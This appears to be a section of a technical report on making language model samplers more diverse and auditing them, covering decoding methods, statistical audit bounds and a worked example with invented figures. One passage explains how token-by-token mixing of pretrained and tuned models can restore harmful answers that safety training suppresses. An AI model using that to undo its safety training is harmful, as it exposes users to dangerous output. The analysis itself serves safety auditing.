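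*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and moves the random choice outside the model. The model lists the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting, and then lists options for each decision in turn. A random number generator picks among the options with equal probability, and the model takes that choice into account when listing the next options. The researchers measured the effective number of distinct answers among 128 samples, counting only answers close to or above the usual quality. For chat prompts to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this number was 2.4 with ordinary sampling, at most 3.5 with top-k sampling at T = 3 or T = 5, and 10.1 with the new method. On creative writing, top-k sampling at these high temperatures did worse than ordinary sampling.

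The external generator matters because when Claude Opus 4.8 chose from its own lists, it favoured options near the middle, and the number for chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3. But equal probabilities also remove the model's preference for ordinary options. If the model would choose one of ten listed options once in ten thousand times, the generator chooses it one time in ten, which makes it a thousand times as likely, whether it is inventive or dangerous.

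### Reasoning in several languages

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, vary the language in which a model reasons before it answers. They start the reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, let the model continue, and then insert an English phrase so that it answers in English. In mixed-language sampling, the model reasons in a different language for each of 15 samples.

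On 100 open-ended questions at T = 0.6, 15 samples from Qwen3-8B contained on average 4.3 functionally different answers when the model reasoned in English and 6.6 when it reasoned in mixed languages. Reasoning only in Hebrew gave 6.2, so a large part of the gain comes from using a language other than English. With mixed languages at T = 1, the model's answers were about as diverse as with English at T = 2. Across four models, reasoning in another language lowered a judging model's quality score by an average of 1 to 2 points out of 100.

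The study also tested questions about cultural values. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 barely changed the spread of Qwen3-8B's answers, but mixing languages increased it by nearly half. With the larger Qwen3-32B, simply asking for novel answers did better than mixing languages, although the study describes mixing languages as consistently best.

Neither test shows whether the method finds correct solutions that English reasoning misses. The quality score covers instruction-following and general quality, but not hidden harm. A developer would have to test each language separately, because safety training may work less well in some than in others.

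### Generating a list of answers together

A model can also produce several answers in one call, each conditioned on the earlier ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompt for five answers, each with a probability. They reason that a tuned model prompted for one joke gives its most typical joke, but prompted for a distribution it gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could describe distributions it failed to sample from.

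On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as prompting for one answer. After preference training, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model writing poems kept 23.8 percent of the pretrained model's diversity when prompted for single answers and 66.8 percent with verbalized sampling. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for two other models and found that verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than single answers or plain lists. They report that the method did not reduce safety.

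Asking for a list of answers may increase diversity more than asking for their probabilities as well. In their human study, raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single answers, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, although the gap between the two kinds of list was larger for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the reference set with the plain request and 87.2 percent with probabilities.

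Small models may be unable to follow the format. When *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the stated probabilities were all zero for 46 of 100 target distributions.

### Dependence between answers

The quantilizer's analysis assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution γ. The answers in a list have the joint probability

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

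where x is the prompt. The second answer depends on the first, and the tenth depends on nine others, so each position has its own distribution. If the model has already given the obvious answers, it may have to turn to unusual ones that it would almost never give alone.

Part of the guarantee still holds for answers generated as a list. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the distribution of an answer picked at random from a newly generated list. The cost of the best answer is at most the total cost of all k answers, so its expected cost is at most k times the expected cost under $\bar\gamma$. This is the best-of-N bound, which doesn't require the answers to be independent. But applying it requires the harm rate for answers generated in lists, which tests on single answers don't measure.

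Dependence also makes harm harder to measure. Suppose harmful answers appear only in one list in a thousand, and all 20 answers in that list are harmful. The harm rate is then 0.001 per answer. A thousand independent answers with that rate would include at least one harmful answer 63 percent of the time, but a thousand answers from 50 lists would do so only 5 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore treat each list as one observation. The same applies to GROOT's solutions when their plans come from a single planning call.

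### Restoring a fixed base distribution

A developer can restore independence by treating everything that leads to an answer as part of one random draw. For a plan z and an answer y, the base becomes

$$\gamma(z,y) = \pi_{\text{plan}}(z \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{answer}}(y \mid x, z).$$

If each answer gets a newly sampled plan, the plan-answer pairs are independent draws from this distribution. Neither the score nor the cost has to depend on the plan, and Taylor's theorem applies as before. For GROOT, this means generating a new tree for each solution and following one random path.

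This also makes a raised temperature easier to account for. If the developer raises the temperature only for the plan, only the plan's tokens contribute to the density ratio. If no pair of plan and answer becomes more than κ times as likely, no answer does either, because an answer's probability is the sum over its plans. For a plan with five open steps like those in the earlier five-token example, at T = 2 with min-p, the largest ratio is about 1,300 and the typical ratio about 2.7, far below the figures for a text with 20 such steps. These ratios compare the procedure with the same two-stage procedure at T = 1, so the developer's harm tests also need to have used plans.

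For lists, the equivalent is to generate a new list each time, keep one answer at random and discard the rest. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to measure the diversity of lists, treating it as the diversity of a random answer from the pooled set. Discarding answers uses a lot of compute, since with lists of 20 the model writes 20 answers for every one kept. A developer can instead keep the whole list, use the best-of-N bound, and count lists when measuring harm. Picking answers according to their stated probabilities also gives a fixed base, but a different one, so the selection rule has to stay the same between testing and use.

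The simplest way to mix languages is to pick one at random for each sample, as Xu and Zhang did when they extended their experiment to 200 samples and about 100 languages. The samples are then independent draws from a mixture that weights every language equally.

### Mixing in whole outputs from the pretrained model

A developer can mix models in the same way. With probability ε, the sampler draws a complete output from the pretrained model $p_0$, and otherwise it draws one from the tuned model π. The expected cost of the mixture is the weighted average

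$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma_\varepsilon}[c] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c].$$

This holds for any cost, so estimates for the two models give an estimate for the mixture. The figures that follow are calculated from this formula with invented probabilities.

Let ε = 0.1 and give each harmful output a cost of 1. The tuned model produces desired outputs with probability 10⁻⁶ and harmful ones with probability 10⁻⁵. For the pretrained model, the figures are 10⁻² and 10⁻³. The mixture then has a desired probability of

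$$0.9\times10^{-6} + 0.1\times10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

and a harmful probability of

$$0.9\times10^{-5} + 0.1\times10^{-3} \approx 1.1\times10^{-4}.$$

Suppose the developer uses best-of-N sampling and accepts at most a one percent chance of harm.

| | Tuned model | Mixture | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired probability | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| Harmful probability | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.001 |
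| Harmful outputs per desired output | 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Draws allowed | 1,000 | 91 | 10 |
| Chance that the draws include a desired output | 0.1% | 8.7% | 9.6% |

The mixture restores coverage, making desired outputs about 1,000 times as likely as under the tuned model and harmful ones about 11 times as likely, so G far exceeds H and the change passes the gain test. But nearly all of the desired outputs and most of the harmful ones come from the pretrained model, so the ratio of harm to benefit is close to that of the pretrained model. Sampling only from the pretrained model does slightly better with a ninth as many draws.

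Any mixture's ratio of harm to benefit lies between those of the two models, so mixing can't improve on the better one. Changing ε mainly changes how many samples the developer needs. If the tuned model had the better ratio, adding the pretrained model would make the bound worse for the same chance of a desired output.

Mixing is more useful when the developer doesn't know which model will produce the best output. At ε = 0.1, the mixture keeps 90 percent of the tuned model's probability on the solutions that model already gives, and adds 10 percent of the pretrained model's probability on the solutions the tuned model has lost. A draw from the mixture is also much less likely to be harmful than one from the pretrained model.

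The developer must still measure the pretrained model's expected cost, which may depend on rare and very harmful text. Giving that model a weight of 0.1 reduces the contribution of such text only tenfold. If the pretrained model's prompt includes worked examples, the harm tests have to include them too. Mixing also requires keeping both models in memory, a drawback that Ahmed and colleagues note in an earlier method by Zhu and colleagues for combining pretrained and tuned models.

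### Mixing at every token

A sampler could instead mix the two models' probabilities at each step:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(a \mid y_{<t}) + \varepsilon\,p_0(a \mid y_{<t}).$$

If the two models' next-token probabilities are mixed, instead of their distributions over whole texts, the expected cost is no longer the weighted average of the two models' expected costs. Sampling from this mixture is equivalent to choosing a model afresh for each token. If the pretrained model is chosen with probability ε = 0.1, the chance that every token in a 100-token text comes from the tuned model is only about 0.003 percent. Almost every output therefore contains tokens from both models, and tests of each model's complete outputs don't show what such combinations do.

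Suppose a harmful output must first agree to a dangerous request and then answer it competently. The tuned model agrees once in a million times, but after agreeing it would answer competently 90 percent of the time. The pretrained model agrees half the time but then answers competently only 1 percent of the time. Whole-output mixing with ε = 0.1 produces a harmful answer with probability 0.0005. Token-by-token mixing can take the agreement from the pretrained model and the competent answer from the tuned model. If the competent answer is a single step, this raises the probability to 0.04, about 80 times as high.

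Token-by-token mixing may also fail to restore useful solutions. Suppose a solution has six uncertain tokens, each with probability 0.1 under the tuned model and 0.46 under the pretrained one. The solution then has a probability of one in a million under the tuned model and about one in a hundred under the pretrained model. With a 10% weight on the pretrained model, whole-output mixing raises the solution's probability to about one in a thousand. Token-by-token mixing with the same weight raises each token's probability only to 0.136, and the solution's to about six in a million. If safety training mainly suppresses the opening tokens of harmful answers, token-by-token mixing can restore those answers while leaving many useful ones effectively absent.

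## Choosing a sampling setting and auditing it

Before using a changed sampler in a quantilizer, a developer needs to know how much it helps and how often it causes harm. Six steps, in this order, give both answers:

1. Fix a reference set of valid outputs and a definition of cost.
2. Compare the tuned and pretrained models' probabilities on the reference set to identify what tuning removed.
3. Sweep sampling settings on development prompts, recording the probability of desired and harmful outputs at each.
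4. Reject settings where the harmful probability grows faster than the desired one.
5. Freeze the whole sampler and audit it on fresh prompts.
6. Choose q from the audited cost.

Suppose a hosting company wants short scripts that free space when a server's disk fills up. Its quantilizer scores each script by how much space it frees on a copy of the server. The score doesn't measure whether anyone needed the deleted files, so a script that deletes a customer's only backup can score very well. The company runs an open model on its own hardware and has tens of thousands of prompts from its records of past disk alerts. All figures for this example are invented.

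### The reference set and the cost

The company's engineers list 40 safe methods, such as compressing old logs or removing duplicate packages, and write a few scripts for each. They also write a rule for deciding which method a sampled script uses, so that renaming variables doesn't count as a new method. A script gets a harm score of 1 if it destroys anything the customer still needs and 0 otherwise. The company measures this by running the script on the copy and checking a list of protected files.

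The engineers should settle the labelling rules before seeing any results, because a rule can decide the outcome. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, had a Google model classify a borrower as low, medium or high risk. With one prompt, the model sometimes gave the wrong category first and then corrected it. Those responses were wrong if only the first category counted, but the prompt scored 100 percent if the whole response counted.

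### What tuning removed

The company scores the engineers' scripts under both models and plots the tuned log-probabilities against the pretrained ones. Most points lie near a straight line with a slope of 1.4, which suggests sharpening. Some fall well below the line, so tuning also lowered the probability of particular methods by more than sharpening would. Three methods are so unlikely under the tuned model that no practical number of samples would include them.

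A temperature near 1.4 is therefore a sensible starting point, although the slope applies to whole-output temperature and the company's sampler works token by token. In ordinary samples at T = 1, 18 of the 40 methods each appear less than once in a thousand scripts. These rare methods include most of the ones that free the most space, so the company defines its desired outputs as working scripts that use them.

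### The sweep

For each of 1,000 past alerts, the company draws 100 scripts at each of four settings. Two of them apply min-p with m = 0.1 after the temperature. G and H are again the factors by which the desired and harmful probabilities grow, here relative to T = 1.

| Setting | Desired scripts per 100,000 | Neglected methods found | Harmful scripts per 100,000 | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
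| T = 1 | 200 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 1.4, min-p | 1,600 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| T = 1.8, min-p | 3,000 | 12 | 120 | 15 | 12 |
| T = 1.8, no truncation | 900 | 14 | 60 | 4.5 | 6 |

Sampling at T = 1.8 without truncation finds the most methods, but H exceeds G, so the company rejects it. Min-p at the same temperature passes on the raw figures, but the baseline contains only ten harmful scripts. Even if all samples were independent, a 95 percent interval for H would run from about 6 to 23, so it is unclear whether the setting helps. At T = 1.4, the intervals are about 7 to 9 for G and 1 to 4 for H. The company chooses this setting because the gain is fairly clear.

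Scripts for the same alert tend to resemble one another, so the true intervals are wider. Resampling whole alerts instead of single scripts would show how much wider. A sweep also can't estimate H if the baseline produces no harmful outputs, in which case the developer has to rely on the audit.

### How many samples the audit needs

If a sampler's harm rate is h, the chance that n independent samples are all clean is

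$$(1-h)^n \;\le\; e^{-hn}.$$

This falls to 5 percent when hn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A clean audit of n samples therefore puts the harm rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Taylor's theorem divides that rate by q, so a developer who accepts a chance of harm of at most b needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q\,b}$$

clean samples. For a 1 percent limit this is 3,000 at q = 0.1 and 30,000 at q = 0.01.

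Smaller tests can be misleading. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also told their model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, then asked it to name the best album ever. At T = 0.8, none of its 50 answers named that album. But that result is consistent with any rate below 6 percent, and at T = 1.3 and T = 2 the model named the album in 4 percent of its answers.

A sampler's true rate of harmful outputs must be far below the limit for an audit to have a good chance of finding none. For 30,000 samples to have a 90% chance of being clean, the true rate must be about one in 285,000, almost 30 times lower than the limit of one in 10,000 that a clean audit would establish. An audit that finds a few harmful outputs still gives a limit, but the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7 with one harmful output, 7.8 with three and 13.1 with seven.

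The company plans for q = 0.01 and audits 30,000 scripts, of which seven are harmful. The harm rate is therefore below 13.1/30,000, or 0.00044, and keeping the chance of harm under 1 percent requires

$$q \ge \frac{0.00044}{0.01} = 0.044.$$

This allows best-of-22 sampling. If desired scripts are as common as in the sweep, 22 draws will include at least one 30 percent of the time. At T = 1, we would expect an audit of the same size to contain three harmful scripts, which would allow 38 draws. Those draws would include a desired script only 7 percent of the time. Raising the temperature is therefore worthwhile here, even though it doubles the harm rate.

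A larger audit would bring the limit closer to the true rate, but not below it. If that rate is 0.0002, as in the sweep, no amount of testing can justify a q below 0.02.

### Why the audit needs fresh prompts

A developer can safely choose q after seeing the audit, because Taylor's theorem holds for every q at once, but choosing the temperature from the same results is not safe. Suppose ten settings all have a true harm rate of one in 10,000, and the developer tests each with 30,000 samples. Each setting has a 5 percent chance of showing no harmful outputs, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 40 percent. If the developer picks such a setting and quotes the 3/n limit, that limit is far less reliable than its stated 95 percent confidence implies.

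New samples on the development prompts would remove this element of luck, but the sampler would still be tailored to those prompts, because developers look at failures, reword instructions and adjust the harm check during the sweep. The audit therefore needs prompts that had no part in these choices. Alerts from one customer's servers are probably alike, so the company should put each customer's alerts entirely in the development set or entirely in the audit.

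The audit should also draw only one script per alert. Suppose one alert in a hundred always led to a harmful script. A random set of 300 alerts would miss all such alerts 5 percent of the time, even if the audit drew 100 scripts for each. Finding no harmful scripts among those 30,000 would therefore limit the average harm rate to about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the same limit that one script per alert would give.

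If the first audit gives a poor result and the company tries another setting, it needs a new set of alerts for the second audit. With two audits at 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one gives a false limit can be as high as 10 percent.

### Harms that a clean audit can miss

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on how often harm occurs. Multiplying that limit by the largest possible cost, which was 1 in the example, gives a limit on the expected cost. Suppose one script in a million would wipe every customer's data, at a cost of 100,000. That adds 0.1 to the expected cost of a single draw, more than 200 times the audited limit, and 30,000 samples would miss it 97 percent of the time. Only a cap on the damage, such as backups that no script can reach, can deal with harm this rare and severe.

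The limit also applies only on average across prompts like the audited ones. Harmful scripts may be much more common for one unusual type of server. Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the temperature does. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best album without mentioning the user's tastes, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 2 reduced the leading album's share only from 90 to 82 percent. Stating that the user was American, with the temperature still at 0.8, reduced it to 36 percent. These percentages come from 50 answers each, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

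Errors in the harm check weaken the limit as well. If the check catches a share s of harmful outputs, a clean audit only shows that

$$h \;\lesssim\; \frac{3}{s\,n},$$

so at s = 0.8 the developer needs 37,500 clean samples instead of 30,000. A check that never catches a particular harm gives no limit on it at all. The company's list of protected files might omit something important, or a script might delete files only at the end of the month. To estimate s, the company needs known harmful scripts of several kinds, including some sampled at the new temperature, where the wording and structure of failures may be different.

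### Defaults and software changes

An audit applies only to the complete sampling procedure it tested, and a developer can easily deploy a different one by accident. In their programming experiment, Skobelev and colleagues set the temperature, nucleus cut-off and maximum length, but they used each model's defaults for top-k and for whether to reason before answering. They did not log which settings took effect or which revision of each model they ran. They acknowledge that the defaults differed, so decoding was not matched across models, which confounds the comparison of the models' diversity.

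Defaults can also change after an audit. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) list a change on 22 May 2025 that lowered the default nucleus cut-off in its main interface from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models. This could make a 500-token output up to about 150 times as likely as before. Raising the cut-off could allow outputs that were previously excluded, so an earlier audit would no longer give any limit.

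To freeze the sampler, the company has to record:

- the exact model version and its numerical precision
- the system prompt, chat format and reasoning mode
- the temperature, every cut-off and penalty, and the order in which the software applies them
- the maximum length and the version of the software

Each output's log should include the sampling values actually in effect, because a configuration file may omit a default. Adding an instruction to the prompt, even a well-meant one, requires a new audit. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's borrower test, asking the model to review or clarify its answer did not reliably help, and some versions of the prompt did worse.

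### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model before deployment by storing its weights with fewer bits. This is called quantization and is unrelated to quantilizers. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version compressed to 3 bits. At a temperature of 0.6, the compressed model's next-token probabilities were as spread out on average as the original's at 0.74. Yet Qwen's developers recommend the same temperature and nucleus cut-off for the original and their own 4-bit version, and people outside Qwen who release 3-bit versions copy those settings.

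With these settings, the 3-bit model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 29.9 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the original. Most of its responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The compressed model came closest to the original at T = 1.01 with no nucleus cut-off, as measured by the version of KL divergence that worked best here. That setting raised accuracy to 52.4 percent, even though lowering the temperature might seem the obvious correction for a distribution that is too spread out.

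Athmaram and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of step. At most steps, compression spreads the probabilities out but keeps the original model's most likely token in first place, so a lower temperature gives a better match. At a few steps, which account for most of the divergence, compression demotes that token, and only a higher temperature gives it back some probability. No temperature or cut-off can restore the original ranking, so no sampling setting can fully recover the audited distribution. Even an ideal method that knew the original's probabilities and chose the best setting at every step removed only 84 percent of the divergence.

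Compression can also have the same effect as loosening the cut-off. Nucleus sampling may remove a token from one version of the model but keep it in the other, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Athmaram and colleagues had to smooth the distributions slightly to avoid this.

Benchmark scores may not reveal such changes. A 4-bit version lost little accuracy overall, but some of its answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The hosting company should therefore sweep and audit the version it will deploy, although the study did not measure harm and can't show whether compressed models are more dangerous. Repeating a sweep takes a lot of computation. Tuning the 3-bit model's temperature on 200 mathematics problems took about 7,800 graded responses and 170 million tokens, and the best setting differed between models and compression methods.

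### Models that restrict sampling

The hosting company can follow all six steps because it controls its model, but users of some leading commercial models can't. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature, nucleus and token-probability settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so users of those last two models can neither raise the temperature nor see token probabilities.

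Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a similar restriction for Claude Opus 5, which returns an error if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. OpenRouter is a service that gives access to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that these settings "will be ignored" for Sonnet. A temperature sweep through OpenRouter would therefore run without an error, but every run would use the same temperature. Before a sweep, a developer can check for this by sampling many answers to one open-ended prompt at the lowest and highest temperatures and seeing whether the spread of answers changes.

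Moving to a new model can change the sampler even if the rest of the code stays the same. Requests that don't specify a reasoning setting run without reasoning on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also offers an option that sends some refused requests to another model, which makes the base distribution a mixture of two models that an audit of Opus 5 alone would not cover.

Users of restricted models can still vary the prompt, for example by asking for a plan first or changing the language of reasoning, and then audit the whole procedure. The audit requires only samples and a harm check. However, the 3/n rule assumes that repeated calls are independent, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody outside the provider can verify this for a closed model.

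They recommend monitoring after deployment by storing the original distribution of answers and measuring how far later samples have moved from it. This can detect a changed default or a new model version, but it detects rare harm poorly. If the hosting company's harm rate rose tenfold, from 0.0002 to 0.002, the total variation distance might change by only 0.0018, and a weekly check of 500 scripts would include no harmful ones 37 percent of the time. The company should therefore repeat the full audit after any known change to the sampler, even if the monitoring shows no difference.
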